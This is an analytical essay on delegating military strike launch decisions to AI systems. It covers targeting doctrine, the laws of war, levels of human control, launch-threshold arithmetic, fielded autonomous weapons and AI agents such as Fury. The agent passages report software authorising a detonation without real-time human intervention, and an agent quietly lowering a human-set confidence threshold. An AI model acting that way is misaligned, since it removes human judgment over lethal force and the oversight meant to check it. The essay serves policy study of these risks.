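# Delegating the decision to launch a military strike to AI systems

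## How a strike is decided and where the launch decision sits

A military strike is an attack on a chosen target with a missile, bomb, shell or armed drone. Many people and machines contribute to a strike, over minutes or weeks. The launch decision, the choice of whether to launch or hold, comes near the end. It has usually belonged to a commander with authority to strike, or to an operator, who controls the weapon within limits set by the commander. When armed forces delegate this decision to an AI system, the system's output can start the attack without anyone having to pass it on.

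AI already does a good deal of work before the launch decision. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave that decision to a person. Embedded AI is built into the weapon, or into the command system that directs it, and its output can take effect directly. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target, through deciding to strike and striking, to assessing the result. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". According to CNN, the law of war makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the chain they may use AI.

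### The kill chain, step by step

Suppose that during a war, a drone's camera picks up an enemy truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a school. The crew will probably drive it away in a few minutes.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lists six steps for US forces to follow in a strike: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This is the latest public edition of US targeting doctrine. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not released it, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*. NATO (2016) uses nearly the same sequence, adding "exploit" before "assess".

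Finding a target is mostly intelligence work. Staff point cameras, radars and listening equipment at places where they expect launchers to appear. When they detect a truck that might be a launcher, it is at first only an "emerging target". An analyst then decides whether it needs quick action, can wait for ordinary planning, or is not a target at all. If it is not a target, it can go on the no-strike list. If the analyst cannot tell, staff keep watching it.

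Fixing the truck means establishing exactly where and what it is. Analysts use more sensors and compare the results until they reach positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic emissions. They also estimate how long the target will stay exposed, because that determines how fast everyone else must work. They then track the truck by keeping it under observation. If it drives under a bridge and the drone loses it, the analysts must fix it again and perhaps find it again.

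Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, called "target". Operations staff check that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may open fire or keep firing. Specialists match a weapon to the truck and estimate the collateral damage, meaning harm to nearby civilians and their property. A military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate in US forces, advises on the law but cannot authorize the strike. The commander who has that authority picks an option or refuses.

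Two rules at this step matter for any plan to automate it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", so a low casualty estimate is not enough to authorise one. And when expected collateral damage exceeds the limit for the theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In the engage step, someone transmits the order, the crew must receive and understand it, and the operator fires. Checks on the target's identity continue throughout, since a change on the ground may still affect the decision. Assessment comes last and covers whether the weapon hit, what damage it did, and whether to strike again.

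Real operations are less orderly than this. Steps overlap, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the first five itself, after a much shorter round of coordination and approval. Even so, several people normally review or authorise a strike before a weapon is used. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that these layers of review and authorisation naturally limit the use of force, partly because they are slow and human attention is scarce. The delay can let the truck escape, but it may also give someone time to notice the school.

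### Four separate acts

People often use "approving a strike" for several different acts. The first is nomination, which does not commit anyone to an attack. An air, land or naval headquarters proposes a target for the joint force commander's list, usually with a file of supporting intelligence.

The joint force commander accepts, rejects or changes the draft target list. Approval makes a target eligible for attack, and subordinate headquarters then assign aircraft and munitions and issue orders. An approved target may still never be attacked, because the weather is bad or the aircraft go elsewhere.

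Launching is the release of the weapon, and the launch decision comes immediately before it. Aborting a strike after launch is a separate decision, possible only with some weapons. An operator can steer some missiles away or call back a loitering drone, but cannot recall an artillery shell.

The differences matter because "a human approved the target" can be true even when a machine made the launch decision. Suppose a commander approves an attack on the launcher on Monday, and on Thursday an AI system detects the truck beside the school and fires. The commander judged that the launcher was worth destroying, but no person judged whether to destroy it beside the school on a school day. An abort button doesn't supply that judgment, because it lets a person interrupt an attack that the system has already begun.

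### Planned strikes and sudden ones

How much remains to be decided at launch depends on how much people decided beforehand. In what the military calls deliberate targeting, the target is already known. Analysts have built a file on it, intelligence agencies have had a chance to object, and the commander has approved it hours or more ahead. The attack may be scheduled, or the target may be "on call", meaning that the plan is ready but the time is not set. On the day of the strike, people use the six steps mainly to confirm earlier decisions, and the person deciding whether to launch mainly checks whether anything has changed.

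Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become reachable during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept that staff may know less about the target before they strike. For the truck beside the school, nearly the whole judgment has to be made in a few minutes.

Armed forces save time by making some decisions in advance. A joint force commander can designate certain kinds of target as time-sensitive and accept a higher risk to hit them whenever they appear. The doctrine lists multiple rocket launchers among the targets that may call for an immediate response. The commander can also pass authority down to whichever command post has the best view of the situation and a direct line to the crew. So human commanders already delegate launch decisions to other humans under advance guidance.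 They hand over the decisions that nobody could make beforehand, including the one about the school in the truck example.

### The three rules of war

The rules for attacks are now mainly in Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. They are also part of customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains.

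Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A missile launcher easily qualifies, but a school qualifies only if soldiers move in or otherwise put it to military use, and it may regain its protection once they leave. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

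If the target is lawful, the attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Queguiner, in a Red Cross journal article on precautions, locates this rule in Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol. The rule gives no formula for weighing children's lives against destroyed launchers, so someone has to make that judgment. If the enemy parked beside the school to shield the truck, it broke the law, but under US doctrine civilians used as shields still count in full unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

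Attackers must take precautions before and during an attack. They must verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, and give warning unless the attack depends on surprise. They must cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm has become excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, adds that the warring parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground. For example, an hour-old picture of an empty school playground is poor support for a strike made as lessons end. The duty to take precautions continues after launch for as long as someone can still stop the weapon.

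For the truck, then, the person deciding has to know or judge at least the following:

- Whether the vehicle is a real launcher, and not a decoy or a similar-looking lorry, and whether it is the same one that the analysts identified.
- Who is in and around the school now, and who will be there when the weapon arrives.
- What destroying the launcher would gain at this moment. A loaded launcher about to fire on a city differs from an empty one on its way to a repair shop.
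- What each available weapon would do at that distance from the building, and whether a smaller warhead or another angle of attack would be enough.
- Whether waiting is an option. The truck might move to an open road, where a strike would endanger nobody, or it might fire first.
- Whether the rules of engagement permit the strike, whether a higher commander has reserved the decision, and whether friendly forces are in the way.
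- Whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch, and until when.

Sensors and software can help with much of this, especially identification and blast prediction. The value of the strike and the acceptable risk to the school are different kinds of judgment, because they depend on what the commander is trying to achieve and what may follow. A Pentagon targeting manual publicized in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) warns that careless targeting can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

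### Degrees of human involvement

There are three levels of human control over the launch decision. Under human approval, or "in the loop", nothing is launched at the truck until a person approves that strike. Under a human veto, or "on the loop", the system launches unless a supervisor stops it in time. With no real-time human control, or "out of the loop", a person activates the system, and after that nobody can approve or stop the individual strike.

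The loop phrases are common in public debate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Official US weapons policy uses other terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition had "human operator". The 2023 edition drops "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, still defines an operator as a person. The White House ordered the Pentagon to review the Directive in 2026.

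In the Directive, an operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for autonomous ones.

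That pairing is useful but imprecise. Under the Directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon can be autonomous even when a person can veto its actions. More importantly for the launch decision, the Directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, and a semi-autonomous weapon may still control when it fires. If an operator marks the truck and the weapon controls when to fire, the weapon is semi-autonomous, yet no person has made the final decision whether to launch. Other sources also use the term differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), for example, applies "semi-autonomous" to on-the-loop systems.

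The wording of the order can also determine whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An operator who orders a drone to destroy a particular truck has selected an individual target. But if the order is to destroy any launcher of a certain model in a valley, the drone selects the target, because a type of target is not a specific target group under the Directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original selection still covers each tank that the swarm then hunts down.

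How useful a veto is depends on the time and information its holder has. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A commander can switch it off, but the gun selects and engages targets by itself, faster than any person can watch and react. If an automated system gave the truck's supervisor three seconds to object, the supervisor would formally hold a veto but could hardly check the schoolyard in that time.

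A weapon's hardware also doesn't determine which arrangement applies. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene while the drone carries out the whole mission. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. So the drone could operate with less human involvement than its users reportedly allow.

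## Ways a machine can be given the launch decision

Armed forces can often hand the launch decision to a machine by changing settings, orders or software, without buying new hardware. There are four main ways. A system that needed an operator's approval to strike can be set to strike unless the operator vetoes it within a time limit. A person can activate a weapon that picks its own target within set limits. A person can pick the target and let the weapon complete the attack on its own. Or a commander can give an AI agent a goal and let it start the strikes. In each case, either a person or the machine has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the weapon attacks.

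### The simplest launch rule

Suppose that software estimates from sensor data a probability p that a target is valid, meaning that it is the military objective it appears to be. Destroying a valid target brings a benefit B. Striking an invalid one, such as a similar-looking lorry, does a harm H. Holding fire counts as zero. The expected value of launching is then pB − (1 − p)H, which is above zero when

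p > H / (B + H)

If B and H are both 10, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. If B is 10 and H is 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. A system that estimates a 0.8 probability that the truck beside the school is a missile launcher will fire under the first setting and hold fire under the second, even though the truck, camera and recognition software are the same.

Only the values of H (the harm of a wrongful strike) and B (the benefit of a rightful one) differ, and whoever chose them made a moral judgment in advance. If B is 10, setting H at 90 means accepting, in borderline cases, one strike on a wrong vehicle for every nine on real launchers, while setting H at 10 means accepting one for every one. A system may instead have only a confidence level, t, above which it strikes, but that level implies that H is t/(1 − t) times B. An engineer who picks 95% has therefore set the harm of a wrongful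 strike at 19 times the benefit of a rightful one, perhaps without meaning to.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how, as systems become more autonomous, people exercise authority more through design, programming and authorisation than at the moment of action, and how that authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators. For example, a programmer might choose the default for H, a commander might adjust it, and the operator might never see it.

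The rule also leaves out the school. Even if the vehicle is a real launcher, a strike on it could kill children. Let C be the expected harm to bystanders, whatever the vehicle turns out to be. The threshold becomes (H + C)/(B + H). With B at 10 and H at 90, a C of 5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, and a C of 10 or more rules out a launch however certain the identification. Nobody can determine C far in advance, because it depends on who is in the school when the weapon arrives. Holding fire may also be worth more than zero, for example if the truck is about to move onto an empty road.

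The formula shows which judgments someone must have made beforehand if no person is going to make them at launch. But it can't replace the legal test, or satisfy the US rule against authorising risks to civilians by numbers alone.

### Approval becomes a veto with a time limit

If a timed veto replaces approval, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it before the time runs out. The system can use the same sensor tracks, list of target types and launch threshold as before. But an operator who doesn't respond because they are unsure, busy with another alert or cut off from the console now has the same effect as one who agrees.

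Ship and missile defences have been able to fire without human approval of each shot for decades. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on US Navy ships, dates from the late 1970s and shoots at fast-moving threats that have got past a ship's other defences, according to the magazine Lightspeed. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object and its computer calculates from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship. If it does, the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can order the gun to hold fire. Patriot missile batteries have a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must order each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the battery launches at tracked objects that meet preset criteria unless an operator intervenes.

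The speed of the incoming weapon limits how long the crew has to decide. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds, which leaves the crew little time to veto a single burst. They exercise most of their judgment beforehand, when they set the criteria for firing and decide to switch the system to automatic. This is easier to accept at sea, where an object heading straight for a warship at that speed is almost always a missile, and the gun is aimed at a machine rather than a person.

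The Bullfrog gun turret is harder to place. Its maker, the Texas company Allen Control Systems, announced in July 2026 that the US Marine Corps had chosen it for a vehicle-mounted air defence system. According to Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, it detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a machine gun at them. Accounts of who fires differ:

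- Mathews (2025), in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, describes a person pressing a button to shoot. The company told Mathews that it automates the aiming and that humans keep full control.
- TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) likewise has the turret presenting targets to an operator for approval.
- An account of a 2024 military trial in Indiana, carried by the trade magazine Defense and Munitions, promotes Bullfrog as able to detect, track, identify and defeat drones autonomously.
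- Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls it fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which would mean a veto.

All four could be true if the turret can fire by itself and the American version waits for a person to press the button. On every account, it finds the target, follows it and aims without a person. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* gives Bullfrog as an example of fielded hardware that meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. That is doubtful for the Marine Corps version if a person really authorises each shot.

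That could easily change. The gun's effective range is about 800 metres, and a drone flying straight at it at 180 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in 16 seconds. Detection, approval and shooting all have to fit into that time, so a unit facing several drones at once would have an obvious reason to prefer a veto over approving each shot. TechSpot noted that the company's footage shows the turret switching from aerial to ground targets, with no visible software safeguard against targeting people. A veto that a commander accepted for drones in an empty sky could then end up applying to people.

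Under this arrangement, the command system in the truck example identifies the launcher, matches a missile to it and gives the supervisor 20 seconds to override the strike. In that time, the supervisor has to open the camera feed, recognise the building next to the truck as a school, work out whether lessons are on and decide whether the strike is worth the risk. A supervisor who is still unsure as the time runs out must either override the machine without being able to say that it is wrong or let the strike go ahead. Under human approval, the same doubt would have meant no strike. If five alerts arrive together, the supervisor has four seconds for each.

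### A person sets the limits and the weapon picks the target

In the second arrangement, before the weapon is activated, people enter an area, a period of time, a type of target and perhaps a list of places to avoid. The weapon then decides which object in the area matches the type and when to attack it. If the radio link works, someone may be able to end the mission or divert the weapon. Otherwise, nobody can intervene before the time or fuel runs out.

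The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons has put several such limits into a draft text. According to JURIST's summary of the April 2026 version, states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter, ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, be able to deactivate it in time, and be able to anticipate and control its effects. Elliot Winter, a law lecturer writing in JURIST, objects that the list does not settle how far an operator should be able to intervene in an attack, and would prefer direct human control throughout. His objection is fair, because a weapon could stay inside its perimeter, keep its mission parameters and still hit something that no person had looked at.

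Radar-hunting loitering munitions are the clearest fielded example of weapons given the launch decision. These drones circle over an area, then dive onto a target and explode. Israel's Harpy, first sold in the 1990s, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library and dives at the source of a match. Its operators choose the area and the radar types beforehand, but nobody confirms each target before the drone attacks. The later Harop adds a camera and an operator who can pick the target or break off the attack.

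Limits on target type work best when civilians own nothing similar. Few civilians operate air defence radars or submarines. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, described by Lightspeed, identifies submarines by their sound and releases a homing torpedo without human approval. However, a radar's signal doesn't show whether the radar is next to an apartment block.

The target type can be as broad as "a person", as it is for South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the gun for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Its software treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and requires an access code, which it checks by voice recognition. If the person doesn't give the code in time, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons, and an operator can override it. Sources disagree on whether it can shoot without an order. A 2008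 study from California Polytechnic State University reported that it had a fully automatic firing mode, but a Samsung Techwin spokesman said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically. South Korea keeps the number deployed secret, so outsiders can't settle the question by watching how units use it.

If the automatic mode exists, it relies almost entirely on the fence to distinguish enemies from everyone else. That may be tolerable in a strip of land that civilians almost never enter, but it doesn't protect a defector who walks across at night without the code.

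In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues in favour of autonomous weapons that, though fallible, they cannot disobey the rules they operate by. This is an advantage over a frightened or vengeful soldier, but it doesn't help when the rule fits the situation badly.

In the truck example, a commander orders a drone on Monday to attack any launcher of a certain model found in the valley between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on Thursday. At noon on Thursday the drone finds the truck beside the school. The model, place and time all match the order, so the drone dives at it without any malfunction. The planners could have drawn an exclusion circle around the school, but such circles protect only the places somebody thought of on Monday. They would not cover a market that opened in a field on Thursday morning, or a school that had moved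 into a church hall because of the war.

### A person picks the target and the weapon finishes the attack

Most drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this link the "tether" and treats it as the main weakness of unmanned systems, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. A typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

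Terminal guidance covers the last part of a drone's flight, usually a few hundred metres to a couple of kilometres. The pilot flies the drone by video, places a marker on the target and confirms it. Software then tracks the marked patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even after the pilot loses the video.

This arrangement delegates the least of the four. The pilot of a one-way attack drone can still turn it away after take-off, so the real launch decision comes when the pilot confirms the lock. After that, the machine controls the steering, and a simple tracker cannot determine that the attack should stop. The pilot can abort only if the link survives, by releasing the lock.

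This matters more when more time passes between lock and impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, about the flight time of some artillery shells, which gunners cannot recall after firing. It takes three minutes to cover five kilometres, long enough for a good deal to change around the target.

The arrangement can fail when the software loses the target, for example because the truck passes behind trees or a second truck crosses in front of it. If the drone can only follow the original patch, it will miss or drift onto something else. If it can search for the truck and lock on again, it is choosing a target by type, as a Harpy does, although the pilot believed that a person had already chosen. The designers also have to decide, before any attack begins, whether a drone with neither a link nor a lock will fly on, circle, return or crash in open ground.

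It is unclear how far forces in Ukraine have gone beyond this. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there, but its paper contradicts itself on full autonomy. It states in one place that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, and in another that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The second claim is narrower and safer to rely on.

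Suppose the pilot finds the truck on an open road and locks on, and then the link fails. The truck turns off and stops beside the school. The drone follows and hits it there. The pilot's decision was sound at the time, but nobody can now carry out the legal duty to call off an attack that has become excessive.

### An AI agent turns a commander's intent into strikes

An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, along with sensor feeds, intelligence reports and its own record of earlier steps. It decides what the order requires, what to do first, where to send each sensor, when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. If it also has authority over weapons, it decides which strikes to launch. People can reject its plan beforehand or halt the whole mission, but they can stop an individual strike only if the system alerts them in time.

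No fielded system is publicly known to do all this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the main US programmes that use agents built on language models. Thunderforge, awarded in March 2025 to Scale AI with Anduril and Microsoft, is for wargaming and planning operations. Contracts with OpenAI in June 2025, and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, cover agents for planning, targeting and other decision support. None of these uses includes launching a strike, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for experiments with agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Davidovic, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, then announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command fleets of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

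The nearest public example is Fury, made by the Californian company Scout AI. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that a commander can tell Fury to find the red vehicle, and Fury works out how, sending other drones ahead as scouts if it can't see the vehicle at once. In its own account of a demonstration, Scout AI (2026) stresses that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before executing it and keeps a human in the loop "for supervision". A TechSpot article describes a Fury demonstration in which a large model passed tasks to smaller ones aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. The software, not a person, cleared one drone to detonate its charge against an unarmed truck, and no human intervened in real time.

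These accounts are consistent if approving a plan is distinct from deciding to launch. The commander approved a plan, Fury adjusted it as the situation changed, and the software authorized the explosion. In standard terms, the commander had at most a veto, regardless of how the company describes the commander's role.

The weapon itself does not need to be autonomous, because an AI agent could fire ordinary guided missiles. CSIS therefore wants the US definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any software that can select and engage targets, wherever it runs.

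Suppose the commander in the truck example types, "Stop the launchers in the valley from hitting the city tonight, and avoid civilian casualties." The agent finds the truck beside the school. The commander hasn't specified whether the casualties to avoid include people in the city whom the launcher might kill, or only those whom the strike would kill. Nor has the commander specified whether the agent should wait for the truck to move, or for how long. The agent might decide well. For example, it might keep a drone overhead and strike on the open road ten minutes later, which neither the Harpy-style drone nor the terminal-guidance drone could have done. But it has to infer H, B and C from one sentence, and the commander may learn what it inferred only from the result.

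### The argument that agents displace human judgment

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that agents of this kind make human judgment ineffectual wherever they operate in the kill chain. The paper's main example is data fusion, the merging of reports and sensor feeds into one picture, rather than the launch. If the argument holds for data fusion, it applies even more strongly to an agent that also launches.

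Davidovic holds that any standard of human judgment should at least require a person's judgment to be part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Four features of AI agents make this harder. An agent has initiative, so it decides when to gather more evidence and when to ask a person. It interprets orders and rules. It breaks a goal into smaller goals and reorders them as things change, which can alter what the commander intended. It also has a memory that changes how it responds next time.

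In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent recalls that tree shade once altered the colour of an enemy vehicle, so it goes ahead this time at a lower level of confidence. This in effect changes the launch rule by moving a threshold that a person had set. The people who chose the area and radar types for the Harpy can point to their choice as the reason for an attack, but here the reason lies partly in what the agent remembered and how it interpreted its instructions. Davidovic concludes that judgment exercised before deployment no longer explains the outcome well enough to count, because the agent's choice and weighing of evidence largely determine why one target was hit and not another.

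Davidovic then answers three objections. The first is that humans already exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent, and that diplomats increasingly accept judgment before deployment as a form of control. Davidovic replies that at some point the human decision is too remote from the outcome to serve its purpose, but concedes that how remote is too remote remains one of the central questions in the debate.

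That concession leaves a gap, but a comparison with ordinary command practice supports Davidovic. Commanders have always given subordinates broad intentions to interpret, and a lieutenant who decides to hold fire near a school supplies human judgment on the spot, which an AI agent in the lieutenant's place would not. The reply is weaker where it assumes that a language model will interpret every rule, even rules written in code. Engineers can put some rules outside the model's control, for instance in a separate circuit that blocks weapon release outside a fixed area, and Davidovic's own recommendations include components of that sort. Human judgment before deployment can still govern whatever such components control, though, like any other limit set in advance, they cannot account for the unexpected market.

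The second objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic doubts this because an agent handles too much, too fast and too unpredictably for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system, which would do its own interpreting. This reply is convincing for data fusion but weaker for launching, because a supervisor can stop one missile without following thousands of sensor readings, and may have time to look at each strike if there are few. The reply is stronger when the agent runs many strikes at once, which is the use companies advertise for such software.

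The last objection, that a human could still have the final say on each strike, is the most important for the launch decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect owns the right type of gun and was seen nearby, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The officer's omission explains the mistake, and the prosecutor's signature on the papers explains very little. Davidovic considers the sign-off "little more than window-dressing" when a commander approves a strike on evidence that an agent has selected, because the commander is in the same position as the prosecutor.

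The analogy shows that a final decision can be only as good as the file behind it, but not that the decision is meaningless. The officer in the story is human, and human analysts leave things out too, so the fault is the omission, whoever commits it. A prosecutor with a full file may decline to charge for reasons the police never considered. A commander can't weigh a school that the agent's file omits, but if the file includes it, the commander can still refuse the strike because the launcher isn't worth the risk to the children, and that judgment would be the reason the truck was not hit.

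Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She instead urges governments to rely less on nominal human involvement, develop better tests and limit how remote human judgment can become. A strict limit on launching is technically simple, because engineers can build the release mechanism to work only when a person authorises that particular strike, whatever the agent has concluded. This would bring the agent back under human approval but lose some of its speed. The person authorising the strike would still need a way to learn about the school without relying on the agent.

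## Why armed forces might hand the decision over

Armed forces might let a machine decide because human approval of each strike takes time, requires a working link to the weapon and occupies trained people. They may also fear that an opponent will delegate first, or believe that software would make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers. The case for delegating is strongest for shooting down missiles, because a defender cannot choose when a missile arrives, whereas a force attacking people or buildings can usually wait.

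### Seconds to respond

In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, uses two examples to argue for automatic responses. The first involves Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield. The United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to aim at. Michael thinks an automatic response would carry little risk because it would hit an incoming weapon in space. The second example is a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

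Real attacks can be just as demanding. At a briefing 103 hours into the 2026 war with Iran, General Dan Caine said that Iran had fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). That averages one weapon every two and a half minutes across the region, but they often arrive in salvos. An operator with 90 seconds to deal with 30 of them would have three seconds for each.

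According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), US policy already lets supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks" skip the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as they target objects. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets under this exception.

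Michael says that the AI company Anthropic, which opposed using its models in fully autonomous weapons, offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach on the grounds that nobody can predict every military use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. If he is right about the exceptions, the two sides disagreed less about missile defence than about whether a permission suited to missile defence should cover all other military uses.

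The argument from speed is weaker for ground attacks. Some ground targets are fleeting, such as a truck-mounted launcher, but even then a person may have time to think. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, describes a strike in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI system. The commander consults a legal officer, questions the allied intelligence staff by radio and approves. The article recommends handling the time pressure through better preparation, with a script for the lawyer's questions and a second approver when the expected harm to civilians is high. ARI, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision, with exemptions for time-critical defence. Five seconds might be enough to spot an obvious mistake, but not to consult a lawyer.

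Speed matters less when the target is a building, because it can't move. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that US planners work to a 72-hour cycle for scheduled air attacks. Removing a two-minute approval from that cycle would save less than 0.05 percent of the time. Most of the possible savings are in the planning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, wrote that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds, while "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

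Faster planning makes human approval a larger share of the time it takes to launch a strike. If software cut planning to 30 seconds, a two-minute approval would take up four-fifths of the total, and anyone trying to speed up the process further would look first at shortening the approval.

### A weapon that has lost its link

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval to strike, so it must either abandon the attack or continue alone. ARI wants legal limits on autonomous weapons but considers this the strongest operational case for removing the human from the decision. Jamming is an easy defence against drones that turn back when they lose contact, but it achieves much less against drones that can attack anyway.

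However, a weapon that loses its link can carry on without choosing a new target, as drones with terminal guidance do. In 2012, the Department of Defense ruled that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not, after losing its link, attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. The rule barely hinders strikes on bridges. It hinders strikes on mobile launchers more, because they may have moved by the time the drone arrives, but a moving target is also more likely to end up beside a school. Armed forces can also protect the link from radio jamming, for instance by having the drone unreel an optical fibre behind it.

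Letting the machine take over when the link fails also gives the enemy some control over when it takes over. An enemy could set out decoys and then jam the link, so that no operator could correct the drone if it mistook them for real targets. ARI warns that the risks of unintended attacks and escalation are highest when nobody can recall the weapon. A navy might accept those risks in open sea where the only ships are warships. In the truck example, it may be better to let the launcher escape than to let the drone decide alone.

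### More targets than approvers

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI against Iran to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Task & Purpose confirmed the declaration was authentic. Former commanders told the outlet that AI's role was to speed up the analysis of when and where to strike, so the figure is not a count of launch decisions made by machines.

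The government filed Stanley's statement to help defeat a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies the data centres behind Elon Musk's Grok models (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). Stanley credited Grok with greatly increasing efficiency, and the government had an interest in making Grok look important. The number of targets is better supported than the efficiency claim, because Caine also gave a figure of over 2,000 at the briefing.

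Ninety-six hours is 5,760 minutes. If one approval desk had handled all 2,000 targets around the clock, it would have had 2.9 minutes for each. Twenty desks would have had about 58 minutes each. The number of desks needed is

desks = targets × minutes per review / minutes available

A 30-minute review of every target would therefore have needed 11 desks, staffed by 33 approvers in three eight-hour shifts. They would need suitable rank and training, but a force that can strike 2,000 targets in four days could probably find them.

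The first day was busier, with US forces reportedly striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. At that rate, one desk handling every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, and twenty desks dividing the targets among them would have had about 29 minutes for each.

Planners had also done much of the work beforehand. Caine, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, described "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" behind the target set. An approver with a well-prepared file mainly has to check what has changed. That check matters because the mistaken US strike on a girls' school in Minab reportedly resulted from outdated data. By the fourth day, US forces were moving from large planned strikes to attacks by aircraft overhead, and were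 using much of their surveillance to hunt for missile launchers. Forces have less time to prepare for targets found that way.

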